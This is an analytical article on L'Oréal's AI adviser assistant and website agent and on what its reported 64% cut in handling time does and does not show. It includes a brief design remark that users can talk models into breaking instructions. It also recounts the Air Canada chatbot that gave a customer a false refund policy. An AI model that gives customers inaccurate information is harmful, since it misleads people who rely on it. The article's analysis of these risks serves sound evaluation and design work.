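# L'Oréal's AI customer service tools and the 64% cut in case handling time

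## What L'Oréal reported in October 2026

L'Oréal, the French cosmetics company, uses two AI tools in its customer service. One, an adviser assistant, is for the advisers who answer customers. They can type an instruction to it while handling a request instead of doing every step by hand. The other, a website agent, deals directly with shoppers on the sites of two L'Oréal brands, YSL Beauty and Kiehl's. It is an AI agent, meaning software built on a language model that can look things up and take actions in other systems as well as write replies.

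On 5 October 2026, PYMNTS, a trade news site that covers payments and retail, published *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI*. It reported that average handling time fell by 64% across 25 North American brands, from about seven minutes to about two and a half. Average handling time is roughly how long an adviser works on each request. PYMNTS also reported that L'Oréal wants to automate 60% of order status requests, in which shoppers ask where an order is or when it will arrive.

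The 64% cut applies only to cases that advisers close. Requests that the website agent resolves don't involve an adviser, so there is no adviser time to measure. Short summaries tend to confuse the two tools, and the article's own one-line description makes this easy to do. It credits the 64% to L'Oréal's "AI customer service tools" and then mentions YSL Beauty and Kiehl's shoppers tracking their orders. Someone who read only that could think a chatbot on two websites had cut service times by almost two thirds. The 60% figure is a L'Oréal target.

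PYMNTS gave the example of an adviser using the assistant to issue a discount code. This used to mean clicking through about 15 screens over ten minutes. Now the adviser types a prompt and the code is ready in about a minute. That 90% cut is well above the average for all cases, and the job was slower than the average case to begin with, so a typical case must have gained less. On the YSL Beauty and Kiehl's sites, the website agent verifies the shopper's identity, fetches live tracking data and replies in language that L'Oréal has approved in advance.

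The figures presumably came from L'Oréal originally, since nobody outside the company could time its advisers. But L'Oréal's technology announcements of June 2025 and June 2026 contain no handling times, and PYMNTS is the source for every number given so far.

L'Oréal is large enough that saving a few minutes per case adds up. It has 40 international brands, more than 95,000 employees and 2025 sales of 44.05 billion euros (L'Oréal, 2026). If PYMNTS counts brands the same way, the 25 in North America are more than half of the portfolio. The company spent over 1.5 billion euros on technology and IT in 2025, about 3.4% of sales, according to *L'Oréal zet in op AI, van laboratorium tot reclamecampagne*, an article in the Belgian retail magazine Gondola. The amount spent on AI is not public.

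### Case, average handling time and automation rate

A case is one customer request, recorded from opening to closing. The customer may write several times, by email, chat or text message, but messages about the same problem normally belong to the same case.

Average handling time is the total working time that advisers spend on cases, divided by the number of cases they handle. In the usual definition the working time has three parts. There is the conversation itself, then any holding time while the customer waits for the adviser to find something out, and then the follow-up work once the conversation is over, such as writing notes or ordering a replacement:

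average handling time = (conversation + holding + follow-up work) ÷ cases handled

Suppose an adviser answers three delivery questions in three minutes each, then takes a complaint about a broken perfume bottle. The complaint takes eight minutes of chat, four on hold while the adviser checks the stock, and three to send a new bottle and write up the case. The four cases take 24 minutes in total, an average of six minutes each, although none of them takes close to six minutes.

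Handling time measures how long advisers work on a case and leaves out most of the time customers spend waiting. If a customer emails on Monday and gets an answer on Wednesday, the case has been open for two days, but the adviser may have spent only four minutes on it. Service departments track the two days separately, usually as resolution time. If handling time has its usual meaning here, the drop from seven minutes to two and a half means that advisers spent less time on each case, but customers may not have got their answers sooner.

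Managers track handling time mainly to work out how many people they need. Handling time multiplied by the number of cases gives the hours of work, so 600 cases a day at six minutes each take 60 hours. Managers can then plan shifts, adding some slack because customers do not write in at an even pace. Handling time also gives a rough cost per case, since wages are the largest expense in most service centres. Managing by handling time alone is risky because advisers can always reduce it by hurrying customers or closing cases too early. Service departments therefore tend to consider it alongside satisfaction scores and the share of customers who have to come back.

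The automation rate is the share of requests of a given kind that are resolved without a human. L'Oréal's 60% goal covers only order status requests. If those made up a third of all customer requests (an invented figure, for illustration), reaching the goal would automate a fifth of the total. "Resolved" is also a stricter test than "not handled by an adviser". A shopper who gives up on a chatbot and closes the window takes up no adviser's time, and a company with loose standards could count that as a success.

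Managers track the automation rate because each automated request removes a whole case from the advisers' workload, while a tool like the adviser assistant only shortens a case. Order status requests, known as WISMO ("where is my order"), are an obvious place to start because they are common in online retail and software can usually find the answer in a tracking record.

### Earlier systems and announcements

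L'Oréal has bought service software from Salesforce, an American business software company, since at least 2019. That November, Netimperative's *L'Oreal hires Salesforce in global digital push* (2019) described a deal under which Salesforce's products supported more than 150 of the group's shopping sites in 63 markets, along with customer service centres in more than ten countries. The brands named included Kiehl's and Yves Saint Laurent Beauté, the two whose sites now have the website agent.

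Salesforce later published an undated account of what its software does for L'Oréal. The account mentions a magazine award from 2021, so it cannot be older than that. L'Oréal's service teams had been working with customer data scattered across different systems. Service Cloud, Salesforce's customer service software, brought the data together so that an adviser could see a customer's purchases, earlier requests and current orders on one dashboard. Some cases opened without the customer doing anything. If a supply problem stopped a YSL lipstick device from shipping, the resulting order error created a case, and the software sent it to an adviser, who could arrange a new shipment before the buyer noticed.

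North America, the region the 64% figure covers, had additional automation. Chatbots from Salesforce's Einstein line of AI features handled basic cases there and offered advisers ways to personalise their messages. Einstein also sorted incoming email by type. Salesforce credits these changes with a 70% rise in adviser satisfaction scores, but it gives no starting level and doesn't say how L'Oréal measured satisfaction. The 70% deserves little weight because Salesforce is advertising its own product.

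The list of features is more useful because it helps explain the seven-minute average. Unless L'Oréal had since dropped these systems, that average comes from a service department that already had chatbots, automatic email sorting and a shared dashboard. The October result would then reflect a change in a department that already used AI.

Asmita Dubey, L'Oréal's chief digital and marketing officer, told Salesforce that Service Cloud had shortened case processing because advisers no longer had to struggle with so many systems. PYMNTS, however, reported that issuing a discount code used to take about 15 screens. These accounts can both be true, because a dashboard that shows everything about a customer does not necessarily let the adviser carry out every task from it, such as issuing a code.

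L'Oréal announced the next step on 5 June 2025, ahead of VivaTech, a yearly technology fair in Paris. L'Oréal (2025) said its "Agentic Consumer Care" project would use Salesforce's generative AI to free its care staff from routine tasks and "augment human interaction, not replace it". The project was one of many items in the announcement, which also included vertical farming and a hair dryer. L'Oréal named no brands or countries for the project and set no target. L'Oréal's *Agentic Consumer Care*, an undated page on the company's website, describes the accompanying stand, where visitors could play either a customer with a problem or the adviser who solves it with the help of AI. Saving time was already a stated aim, along with higher customer satisfaction.

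The phrase about augmenting people suits the adviser assistant well enough, but it suits the website agent less well. When a shopper asks Kiehl's where a parcel is and software answers, there is no human interaction to augment. L'Oréal could fairly reply that it meant to relieve its advisers of such routine tasks. But then "not replace it" can only be a promise about the remaining requests, and L'Oréal wants software to handle 60% of one common kind of request.

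VivaTech's speaker page *Isabelle Lafont* lists L'Oréal's global head of care and consumer experience in a session with Salesforce about care staff working with generative AI. Salesforce's notice for another joint session, *L’Oréal : IA Agentique pour un service consommateur augmenté*, names Agentforce, its platform for building AI agents. The notice mentions simpler work for advisers and new sources of revenue, an aim that L'Oréal left out of its 2025 announcement. Salesforce is the likely supplier of both tools in the October article, though this is an inference from the partnership.

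The term "AI Care Agents" appeared on 11 June 2026, before that year's VivaTech. L'Oréal used it once, in a sentence about its Beauty Knowledge Graph, the company's name for its accumulated expertise in a form that software can use. The care agents were one of three outlets for that expertise, along with a beauty assistant on WhatsApp and product recommendations on Noli, an online marketplace that L'Oréal backs. That sounds more like skincare advice than parcel tracking, but L'Oréal did not give enough detail to show whether it meant the software now running on the YSL Beauty and Kiehl's sites. The emphasis had still moved from what AI would do for L'Oréal's staff, the subject of the 2025 announcement, to software that the company called agents.

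L'Oréal most recently discussed AI in public at two investor days in Paris on 30 November and 1 December 2026. ABC Bourse's *L'Oréal mise gros sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), a French financial news report, covers the analysts' reactions and does not mention customer service. Barclays thought AI could lower L'Oréal's costs by about 5% and that the company was inclined to put the savings back into supporting sales. Jefferies was more cautious, citing the cost of tokens, the units of text by which AI suppliers charge. The group spends an estimated 10 million euros a year on tokens, which is under 1% of its 2025 technology spending, but Jefferies expects that this cost could grow and reduce the savings.

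L'Oréal said at the investor days that online sales now bring in 31% of its revenue, which bears indirectly on customer service. Netimperative reported a share of a little over 13% for the first half of 2019, and Barclays understood management to have something near 50% in mind for the longer run. Some online orders go through other retailers, who answer for their own deliveries, but customers will ask L'Oréal about the rest. It is hard to know from outside whether the company told investors anything about the tools that answer those questions because, as Barclays noted, L'Oréal chose not to broadcast the whole meeting.

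## How the adviser assistant and the website agent work

Salesforce supplies both tools in the October article. L'Oréal (2025) had named it as a partner without naming a product. Salesforce's *Agentforce customer stories*, a page of short advertisements for its AI agent platform, has an entry for each tool. The website agent's entry lists order updates at any hour, verification of shoppers and the handover of complex questions to advisers. The adviser assistant's entry gives the same 64% and 25 brands as PYMNTS, but in its headline Salesforce promises cases "up to 64% faster", which would make 64% the best result rather than the average. Salesforce left out the "up to" in another list of its customers.

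L'Oréal also uses Agentforce for a third job, helping owners of its AirLight Pro hair dryer when something goes wrong. L'Oréal's *The Beauty Knowledge Graph*, an undated web page, lists "AI augmented Care Agents for YSL Beauty" among the company's AI services. That sounds like the software on the YSL Beauty site, but it may mean advisers who have an AI tool, because L'Oréal also calls its human staff care agents. The "AI Care Agents" in the June 2026 announcement could also be either software or human advisers.

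Salesforce's entries are about a sentence long and don't explain how the tools work. But developers build most AI agents of this kind in much the same way, so it is possible to outline how each tool handles a request, though L'Oréal's own installation may differ in the details.

### A discount code

Suppose a customer's Kiehl's order arrived a week late and the adviser wants to offer 15% off the next one. Creating the discount used to take about 15 screens and ten minutes. The adviser probably had to find the customer's record, open the promotion system for the right brand, choose a type of discount, set an amount and an expiry date, and copy the code into the reply.

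The adviser might type "15% off her next Kiehl's order, it came late". The language model inside the assistant can only produce text, so it can't create a discount code itself. The software around the model therefore sends it the adviser's prompt and a list of permitted actions. Each action has a name, a short description of its purpose, and the details it needs, called parameters. For a discount code, the parameters might be the customer, the brand and the amount.

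The model picks the action that fits the prompt and fills in the parameters. The brand and the amount are in the prompt. The prompt refers to the customer only as "her", but the adviser has a case open, and the software can pass the customer's identity to the model. If a parameter is in neither the prompt nor the case, a well-built assistant asks the adviser instead of guessing. The model then writes a short request in a fixed format, equivalent to "create a discount code for customer 48213, brand Kiehl's, 15%".

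Ordinary software then checks the request against fixed rules, such as a limit on what advisers may give away, and passes it to the company's promotion system through an API, a channel that lets one program use another. The promotion system makes the code as it did before and sends it back. The model puts the result into a sentence for the adviser, who checks it and gives the customer the code.

This arrangement limits only some of the damage a model can do. If the model changes 15% to 50%, the ceiling blocks it. If it picks the wrong brand, which is a real risk with 25 of them, the code will be valid but the customer won't be able to use it, and only the adviser can notice the mistake.

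Most of the nine minutes saved must have been spent moving between screens, waiting for them to load and entering the same details more than once. Computers could already generate a code in a fraction of a second, and the adviser still has to decide whether to offer a discount and how large it should be. That decision now fits into the one remaining minute, along with the typing and reading. Some of the 15 screens may have served a purpose, such as showing whether the customer had already received a code that month. If so, either the software now makes those checks or they are no longer made.

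If the time saved is mostly navigation, a language model was not strictly necessary. A developer could have added a discount button with three fields to the advisers' dashboard. The model's advantage is that a single text box can replace dozens of such buttons, so advisers don't have to learn where each one is. This helps a company with many brands and many slightly different procedures more than one with a few simple screens. A company whose advisers could already issue a code in two minutes could not expect to save nine minutes.

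Salesforce sells the rest of its service software with a similar argument. CX Today's *Salesforce Launches Agentforce Service* describes a workspace that shows a customer's case history and product use in one interface, so service staff don't have to switch between systems. The workspace also suggests next steps and detects changes in the customer's tone. Salesforce told the trade site that some teams had cut their resolution times by 32% this way. That figure isn't comparable to L'Oréal's 64%, which measures handling time.

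Faster navigation is unlikely to explain the whole 64%, however. Most customers don't need a discount code, and an adviser explaining how to use a serum has few screens to skip. According to Salesforce's entry on the adviser assistant, it also drafts replies and "validates intent", which presumably means checking what the customer wants before the adviser acts. Drafting may account for more of the time saved in a typical case than in the discount code case.

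The assistant needs information about who the customer is and what has happened so far to write a useful draft. L'Oréal supplies this through Data 360, a Salesforce product that combines customer data from different systems. Salesforce has described in more detail how this works at Bouygues Telecom, a French phone company whose staff use an assistant named Iris. The customer records stay in three separate places, including Google's cloud and the company's own storage. Iris reads them through a single customer profile, which links to the original records without copying them and updates as cases progress. Its answers can therefore reflect the customer's phone plan and any open complaint.

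Staff at Bouygues Telecom ask Iris questions, then decide how to use the answers and what to tell the customer. If an answer looks wrong, they ask again. Salesforce calls this human control the most important safeguard, and L'Oréal's advisers would provide the same safeguard if they read every draft before it goes out. Its effectiveness depends on how closely they read, and an adviser who closes cases in about two and a half minutes has little time to look for a mistake in a fluent paragraph.

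### An order status request

On the YSL Beauty site, the website agent answers shoppers without an adviser checking its replies first. When a shopper asks about a late parcel, for example, the agent has to find the correct answer without help.

The website agent first has to recognise what kind of question it has received. Shoppers rarely use the words "order status". They write that they are still waiting for a lipstick, that the parcel should have come on Tuesday, or just "where is it??". Language models are much better at recognising such questions than older chatbots, which looked for keywords or made people choose from a menu.

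The agent then has to verify the customer's identity, because an order record contains a name, a home address and a list of purchases. Online shops commonly ask for the order number and matching email address, or send a one-time code to the address on file. Having ordinary software check these details is safer than leaving the decision to the language model, which people can sometimes talk into breaking its instructions. A careful developer also restricts later lookups to the verified customer's own orders, so that a shopper who tricks the model still can't see anyone else's.

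Once the shopper has passed, the agent looks up the parcel. It has to get this information from the company's systems because a language model's training data doesn't cover recent shipments. Salesforce has described this step at Grupo Falabella, a Chilean retailer that also uses Agentforce. There, the AI agent sends an API call to the retailer's e-commerce platform through custom software that connects the two, and gets back live order data such as delivery dates and delays.

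Falabella's agent handles general questions, such as those about a store's opening hours, differently from order status requests. The software searches the company's help articles and gives the most relevant passages to the model, which writes an answer from them. This technique, known as retrieval-augmented generation, works for a much wider range of questions. However, the model has to combine passages that may be out of date or only partly fit the question, whereas for an order status request it only has to report what is in a record.

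Even when the lookup works correctly, the record can be wrong. If a courier marks a parcel as delivered but leaves it with a neighbour, the agent will tell the shopper that it has arrived, which doesn't help them find it.

L'Oréal's agent then replies in approved wording, and if all goes well the request ends there. If the shopper wants something the agent can't do, such as sending the parcel to a different address, it should hand the case to an adviser. Salesforce's entry confirms that L'Oréal's agent passes on complex requests but doesn't define "complex". Usual reasons for a handover include a failed verification, a lookup that returns nothing, a question outside the agent's scope and a customer who asks for a person.

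A good handover gives the adviser the conversation so far, so that the shopper doesn't have to explain everything again and the adviser doesn't have to repeat the agent's lookups. Salesforce presented this kind of handover at its annual conference, Dreamforce, using the American homeware retailer Williams-Sonoma as the example. Williams-Sonoma staff who take over a case can also see the customer's recent purchases and a score for how much the customer is likely to spend over the years. Falabella's AI agent can also open a new case for a customer. A similar feature would be useful to L'Oréal at night, since its website agent gives order updates around the clock and advisers presumably don't all work those hours.

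These requests may make up a large share of cases. Merkle (2025), a marketing agency, shared slides from a Dreamforce session in which Salesforce put order tracking and status at 70% of all cases. If that were true of L'Oréal, meeting its target of automating 60% of order status requests would remove 42% of its cases. But the number comes from Salesforce's 2023 sales research, and Salesforce used it to argue that companies should connect their order data. A cosmetics company also gets many questions about shades, ingredients and skin reactions that a shoe shop does not, so L'Oréal's share is probably lower.

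### What the company decides beforehand

Setting up either tool mostly means deciding what to tell the model, what it may do, which records it can access and when it must stop trying.

The instructions are ordinary text that the model receives with every request. They might include keeping replies short, verifying a shopper before discussing an order and avoiding medical advice. Models follow such instructions most of the time, so developers use permissions to prevent things that must never happen. For example, a company can instruct its website agent not to give refunds, or it can leave refunds off the list of permitted actions. Only the second is certain to work, because a model without a refund action cannot issue a refund, whatever a shopper persuades it to write. It could still promise one.

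The two tools need different permissions. L'Oréal's advisers could already see the customer's record and issue codes by hand, so their assistant can safely have much the same access. Strangers use the website agent, which needs to read the tracking data of one verified person, and there is little reason to give it access to much else.

Salesforce has been trying to make the instructions easier to write and change. At a company event, it showed Agent Script, a scripting language that lets businesses set limits for an AI agent in everyday words. CX Today's *Salesforce’s Zahra Bahrololoumi CBE Unveils How Global Brands Are Building Agentic Enterprises* describes the demonstration, in which Gemma, an AI agent for the jewellery company Pandora, at first failed to offer a customer an appointment. The Pandora team adjusted the logic on the spot, and the new version went out to every channel at once.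 This is convenient, but a bad change would spread just as fast, and companies still need time to test their changes.

Companies can now buy much of this work ready-made. *Salesforce deploys new AI agents amid rising AI adoption* (Tredger, 2026) describes a set of AI agents that Salesforce released in September 2026, each for one job, such as helping shoppers or answering service questions. Linda Saunders, who runs Salesforce in South Africa, told Tredger that customers no longer have to build an agent from scratch and can connect one to the data and processes they already keep in Salesforce. L'Oréal announced its project more than a year before that release, so it may have had to do more of the building itself, but it had the advantage of already having its customer records and service department on Salesforce's software.

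Turning a working demonstration into a dependable service seems to be the difficult part. Ariel Kelman, Salesforce's president and chief marketing officer, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that it is "not that hard to make an agent work 95% of the time" but that this isn't good enough. At that rate, an AI agent that handles 2,000 requests a day would leave 100 customers a day with a wrong answer or none.

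### Preapproved wording

According to PYMNTS, the website agent uses only preapproved language. In the strictest version of this approach, staff write reply templates with gaps, such as "Your order left our warehouse on [date] and should reach you by [date]". The model chooses the template that fits, and ordinary software fills in the dates from the tracking record. In a looser version, the model writes the reply itself, under instructions to use only approved phrases. The word "only" suggests templates, but PYMNTS' wording could describe either version.

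The main benefit of templates is that the agent can't invent promises. A model writing freely might tell an annoyed customer that the parcel will certainly arrive tomorrow, or that the company will refund the shipping, because helpful replies tend to sound like that. A template offers a refund only if somebody at L'Oréal wrote that offer into it. The company's lawyers can also read thirty templates in an afternoon, but nobody can read every reply a model might write. If a template turns out to be misleading, L'Oréal only has to correct it once.

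Brand tone is another reason to use approved text, and it matters for a company like L'Oréal. YSL Beauty customers pay partly for a feeling of luxury, while Kiehl's, which began as a New York pharmacy, has a plainer style. A model can imitate both, but its tone may slip in a long conversation, whereas approved text stays the same at any hour, even when a customer is swearing.

Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer the wrong policy on bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers to people who travel because of a death in the family. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about these fares. It answered that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt bought the tickets, flew and applied, but Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow applications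 after the trip. The chatbot's answer had linked to another page of the site that gave the correct rule.

Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which deals with small claims. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that a customer has no duty to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

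This tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the sum was tiny. But its reasoning is a problem for any company that lets a model write freely to customers, because it removes the easiest defence. If customers have no duty to confirm a chatbot's answers elsewhere, a disclaimer asking them to do so would be of doubtful use. Companies can avoid paying for false promises most cheaply by preventing the software from making them.

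Approved wording can still be wrong, and the Air Canada case may be an example. The airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it had used. The conversation took place around the time ChatGPT came out, when most company chatbots still gave answers that staff had written in advance, so the false sentence about the 90 days may have been one of those. If so, an approved text contradicted the airline's own policy, and the same could happen at L'Oréal if nobody updated a template after the delivery terms changed. A model can also choose the wrong template and send a customer whose parcel is missing an approved message saying that it is on its way.

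Because its wording is restricted, the agent can't give a useful answer about a situation that nobody foresaw. For example, a shopper might ask whether a perfume will arrive before she flies to Lisbon on Friday, and whether her sister could collect it if not. The tracking record contains only part of the answer. A person would explain the rest in two sentences. An unrestricted model would too, but it might offer a collection service that doesn't exist. A template gives her only the expected delivery date, so she has to work out the rest herself or wait for an adviser.

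Salesforce Ben, a website for people who work with Salesforce products, tried the jewellery company Pandora's live customer service after hearing about Gemma's abilities at Dreamforce. The reviewer had to go to the contact page to find an AI agent, and thought it was a good alternative to reading the list of frequent questions but not much more. Salesforce explained that the agent answering service questions on Pandora's website was Clara, which handles frequent questions and order status. L'Oréal's website agent does similar work. Such a narrow agent is dull to demonstrate, but it may be enough for a customer who only wants to track an order.

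## What the 64% figure measures and what it leaves out

The 64% comes from a before-and-after comparison, which looks at the same service department at two different times. Average handling time was about seven minutes at first and about two and a half later:

(7 − 2.5) ÷ 7 = 0.64

Both times are rounded. On their own they would fit any cut between about 58% and 70%.

The change looks bigger when expressed as output. Cutting the time per case from seven minutes to two and a half lets an adviser close 24 cases in an hour of working time instead of 8.6, or 2.8 times as many. The time needed for a thousand cases falls from about 117 hours to about 42, which saves 75 hours, or roughly two weeks of work for one full-time adviser.

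An adviser who did nothing but handle cases for seven and a half hours would close 180 a day after the cut, up from 64 before it, but few people could keep that up. L'Oréal's real gain in cases per adviser is probably smaller, because handling time leaves out breaks, training and time when no customer is waiting.

### Whether discount codes could explain the cut

The discount code is the only task with its own reported times, which fell from ten minutes to one. That nine-minute saving is twice the average of 4.5 minutes saved per case. If no other task had become faster, half of all cases would have to involve a discount code to produce that average.

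The numbers fit together. If half of the cases took ten minutes and the other half took four, the average would be seven. Cutting the first half to one minute and leaving the rest alone would bring the average to two and a half. But then half the customers who contacted L'Oréal would be getting a discount, which would be expensive for the company.

One case in ten is a more plausible share for discount codes, though it is invented. If 100 cases averaged seven minutes, the ten discount code cases would take 100 of the 700 minutes, and the other 90 would take 600, or 6.7 each. Afterwards, all 100 cases take 250 minutes, including ten minutes for the discount codes. That leaves 240 minutes for the other 90 cases, or 2.7 each, so their handling time must have fallen by 60% too.

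Other cases, such as refunds, replacement orders and changes of address, may also involve a lot of clicking, as the discount code case does. If half of L'Oréal's cases are like this, faster navigation could still explain most of the cut. Otherwise, much of the saving must have come from elsewhere, most likely from the replies the assistant drafts.

### Case mix

A change in case mix, meaning the proportions of short and long, easy and hard cases, can also change an average. The website agent alters the mix by taking order status requests, which are probably shorter than most, away from the advisers.

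The numbers in this example are invented. Of 100 cases, 40 are order status requests that take an adviser four minutes each, and 60 are other requests that take nine minutes each. The average handling time is seven minutes. The website agent then resolves 24 of the 40 order status requests, which would meet L'Oréal's 60% target. The advisers work at the same speed as before.

| | Advisers' total work | Cases in the average | Average |
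|---|---|---|---|
| Before the website agent | 700 minutes | 100 | 7.0 minutes |
| After, leaving out automated cases | 604 minutes | 76 | 7.9 minutes |
| After, counting automated cases as zero minutes | 604 minutes | 100 | 6.0 minutes |

The advisers have 14% less work, but their average handling time has gone up because the cases the website agent took over were shorter than the rest. A manager who looked only at that average would conclude that the agent had made things worse. If the company counts the automated cases as zero minutes, the average for the same day falls by one minute.

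PYMNTS described advisers closing cases in about two and a half minutes, which suggests that the 64% figure excludes automated cases. Even if those cases were counted as taking no time, they could not account for much of the cut. If advisers worked at their old speed, software would have to resolve about 64% of all cases to lower the average that far, but L'Oréal is aiming for 60% of just one kind of request. If anything, the website agent makes a large cut harder to achieve, because it leaves the advisers for YSL Beauty and Kiehl's with the longer cases.

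Case mix can also make advisers look faster. If a delivery problem before Christmas brings in many short, similar questions, the average handling time drops even though nobody is working differently. In the invented example, doubling the order status requests from 40 to 80 would lower the average to 6.1 minutes. That fall is small compared with L'Oréal's. A 64% cut would bring the average down to about two and a half minutes, which is impossible with any mixture of four-minute and nine-minute cases.

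A US government phone line is an example of how much zeros can change an average. The Social Security Administration (2025), which pays pensions and disability benefits, announced that it had cut the average wait from 30 minutes in January 2025 to seven in September. This is the time customers spend waiting, not the time staff spend working, but zeros affect both averages in the same way.

SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, found that the published figures were accurate. But callers with an estimated wait of more than five minutes can ask for a callback, and the agency records a zero-minute wait for anyone who accepts the first offer. In September, callers who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes on average, while those who chose a callback waited about an hour. Over the year, 23.8 million callers received a callback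 and 9.3 million waited on the line, so most of the waits in the agency's average were probably recorded as zero.

The agency's method is defensible, since people expecting a callback can do other things while they wait. But few callers would guess from "seven minutes" that the typical choice was between 19 minutes on hold and an hour's wait for a callback. The average also leaves out the waits on about 25 million other calls that year that ended without any service.

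### How the software records time

The 64% could refer to either of two measures in Salesforce's service software, which L'Oréal's advisers use. Salesforce's technical reference page *AgentWork* defines "HandleTime" as the time from when a worker accepts a piece of work until the worker closes it or the time allowed for follow-up runs out. "ActiveTime" counts only the time the worker has that piece of work in view, and pauses when the worker switches to another tab in the program.

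The difference is large when advisers have several chats open, which the software allows. An adviser might accept one chat at 10:00 and another at 10:02, alternate between them, and close them at 10:10 and 10:12. The handle time is ten minutes per chat, or 20 in total, although the adviser worked for only 12. The active time for both chats adds up to 12 minutes at most. If a company switched from handle time to active time between its two measurements, its average would fall from ten minutes to six or less without any change in the work. Nothing suggests that L'Oréal did this, but anyone comparing two averages has to rule it out.

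Simultaneous chats also affect how many cases advisers close per hour. If advisers used to have two chats open at once for seven minutes each, they were closing about 17 cases an hour, twice the 8.6 calculated above. If they now take one chat at a time and finish it in two and a half minutes, they close 24. Their output is then 1.4 times what it was, which is a good result but much less than 2.8 times.

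Transfers can make cases look shorter too. When one worker passes a case to another, Salesforce's software starts a new record, so an eight-minute case shared equally by two advisers can appear as two four-minute records. The same table can also hold work done by AI agents, so anyone calculating the advisers' average has to remove those records first.

Other suppliers measure handling time differently. A help page from Genesys, which makes call centre software, defines *average handle time (AHT)* as the total time divided by the number of interactions, so a customer who calls three times about one problem could count three times. Pega, another software company, defines *handle time* separately for each channel. For a phone call, it is the sum of the usual three parts. For an email, it is the total time needed to process the message. For an automated phone menu, it is the time the caller spends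 in the menu, even though no employee is working.

L'Oréal's average handling time depends on which channels it covers. Two and a half minutes is easy to believe for an email, because the adviser only has to read the message, check a drafted answer and send it. It is tight for a live chat, because handle time includes the time the customer spends typing or looking for an order number, and an AI assistant can't speed up the customer's typing. It would be remarkable for a phone call, which includes a greeting at the start and notes at the end. If L'Oréal's customers moved from phone to email between the two measurements, part of the 64% cut could come from that change.

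### What else may have changed

A before-and-after comparison of handling times includes the effects of everything else that changed in the same period. Advisers gain experience, managers change the rules for closing a case, and companies usually buy more than one piece of software at a time. An undated page from CIO, a trade publication for IT managers, describes L'Oréal's customer care teams using AI from another supplier, Sprinklr, to handle simple questions automatically and add channels such as WhatsApp. If L'Oréal introduced or extended Sprinklr's AI in the same period as the adviser assistant, the channels and the mix of cases changed too.

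The older chatbots in North America may have lengthened the seven-minute average by removing easy cases. Because those chatbots were already in use, the 64% also doesn't show what the assistant would do for a company starting with no automation.

What the 64% figure measures depends on when L'Oréal recorded the original handling time of seven minutes. In an undated account of the older service systems, Salesforce reported that more than 200 L'Oréal shopping sites used its software. Salesforce (2022) gave the same number, so those systems were probably running by the end of 2022. If the seven minutes are from before then, the 64% cut is the combined result of several years of new software.

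The choice of starting date can change a percentage a great deal. According to SSA OIG, the average wait on the Social Security phone line was 12 minutes in September 2024, 30 minutes in January 2025 and seven minutes in September 2025. The wait therefore fell by 77% from January, but by 42% from the previous September. January was the year's peak, while a new law affecting more than 3.2 million people was bringing in extra calls. The equivalent peak for a cosmetics company would be the weeks around Christmas, and comparing those with a quiet spring could make almost any tool look more effective than it is.

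The phone line also shows how hard it can be to separate causes. The agency had a new phone system with an AI chatbot that answers 74 common questions, and the number of calls handled by automation rose from about 300,000 a month to almost 2.9 million. But in July 2025, the agency also began moving about 1,000 local office employees a day to the phones. The average wait fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. Someone who compared only January with September could easily credit the chatbot with those employees' work. The auditors credited both the technology and the staff changes, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

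L'Oréal could avoid most of these problems by giving the assistant to some advisers and not to others over the same period. Seasons, new products and other software would then affect both groups. The groups would need to be comparable, because volunteers for a new tool are often the people who already work fastest.

The 64% figure also depends on which cases L'Oréal counted. Salesforce's entry attributes the cut to advisers across 25 brands, which could mean all their cases or only those in which they used the assistant. Advisers will tend to use it where it helps most, so averaging only those cases would overstate the department's gain.

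### Shorter cases and repeat contacts

Even a correctly measured cut in handling time can hide worse service. Suppose a customer orders a foundation and a lipstick, but the box contains only the foundation. She writes that her lipstick hasn't arrived. The assistant drafts a polite reply saying that the parcel was delivered on Thursday, and the adviser reads it quickly, sends it and closes the case after two minutes.

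The customer writes again, this time with a photograph of the box. A second adviser apologises, asks her to fill in a form for missing items and closes the case after two and a half minutes. When she writes a third time, with the form, another adviser spends three minutes sending her a new lipstick.

The three cases took 7.5 minutes in total, an average of 2.5 minutes each. An adviser who spent seven minutes on the first case could have asked what was in the box, checked the packing record and sent the lipstick that day. That would have been less work for L'Oréal and much less trouble for the customer, but the average handling time would have been seven minutes, almost three times as long.

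This appears in the figures only if each new message opens a new case. Messages about the same problem normally belong to one case, but a message sent after an adviser has closed that case may well open another. A company can check by counting how many customers write again within, say, a week of a case closing.

Repeat contacts are unlikely to have cancelled out L'Oréal's whole saving, though. Advisers would be back to seven minutes per problem only if each problem took an average of 2.8 cases. If one customer in five had to write a second time, and nobody had needed to before, the time per problem would be three minutes, a cut of 57%. If half had to, the cut would be 46%. Customers would bear most of the burden, since they would have to explain the problem again and wait for another answer.

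Faster handling can also improve service. A customer in a live chat would rather wait one minute for a discount code than ten, and an adviser who no longer copies details between screens has fewer chances to make mistakes. Handling time alone doesn't show whether a case is like these or like the one with the missing lipstick.

### Figures that L'Oréal could add

L'Oréal's pages about the project and Salesforce's entry leave out details that would make the 64% much easier to judge. Neither source includes the dates of the two measurements, the channels covered, the number of chats that advisers handle at once or the share of customers who write again. Customer satisfaction, errors and the cost of the tools are also missing. L'Oréal had named satisfaction as an aim alongside saving time, but there is a published figure only for time.

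On the same page, Salesforce advertises 90% fan satisfaction for Formula 1 alongside an 80% gain in speed, but it gives no satisfaction figure for L'Oréal. A company that had seen a large rise would have had good reason to mention it, though the missing figure doesn't mean that L'Oréal's customers are less satisfied than before.

A satisfaction score also has to include customers who deal only with the automated service. On the Social Security phone line, 87% of callers who answered a survey after their call said their problem was solved on the first contact. But SSA OIG found that callers who dealt only with the automated service could not take that survey. If L'Oréal surveyed only customers who had spoken to an adviser, the score would not show how well the website agent works.

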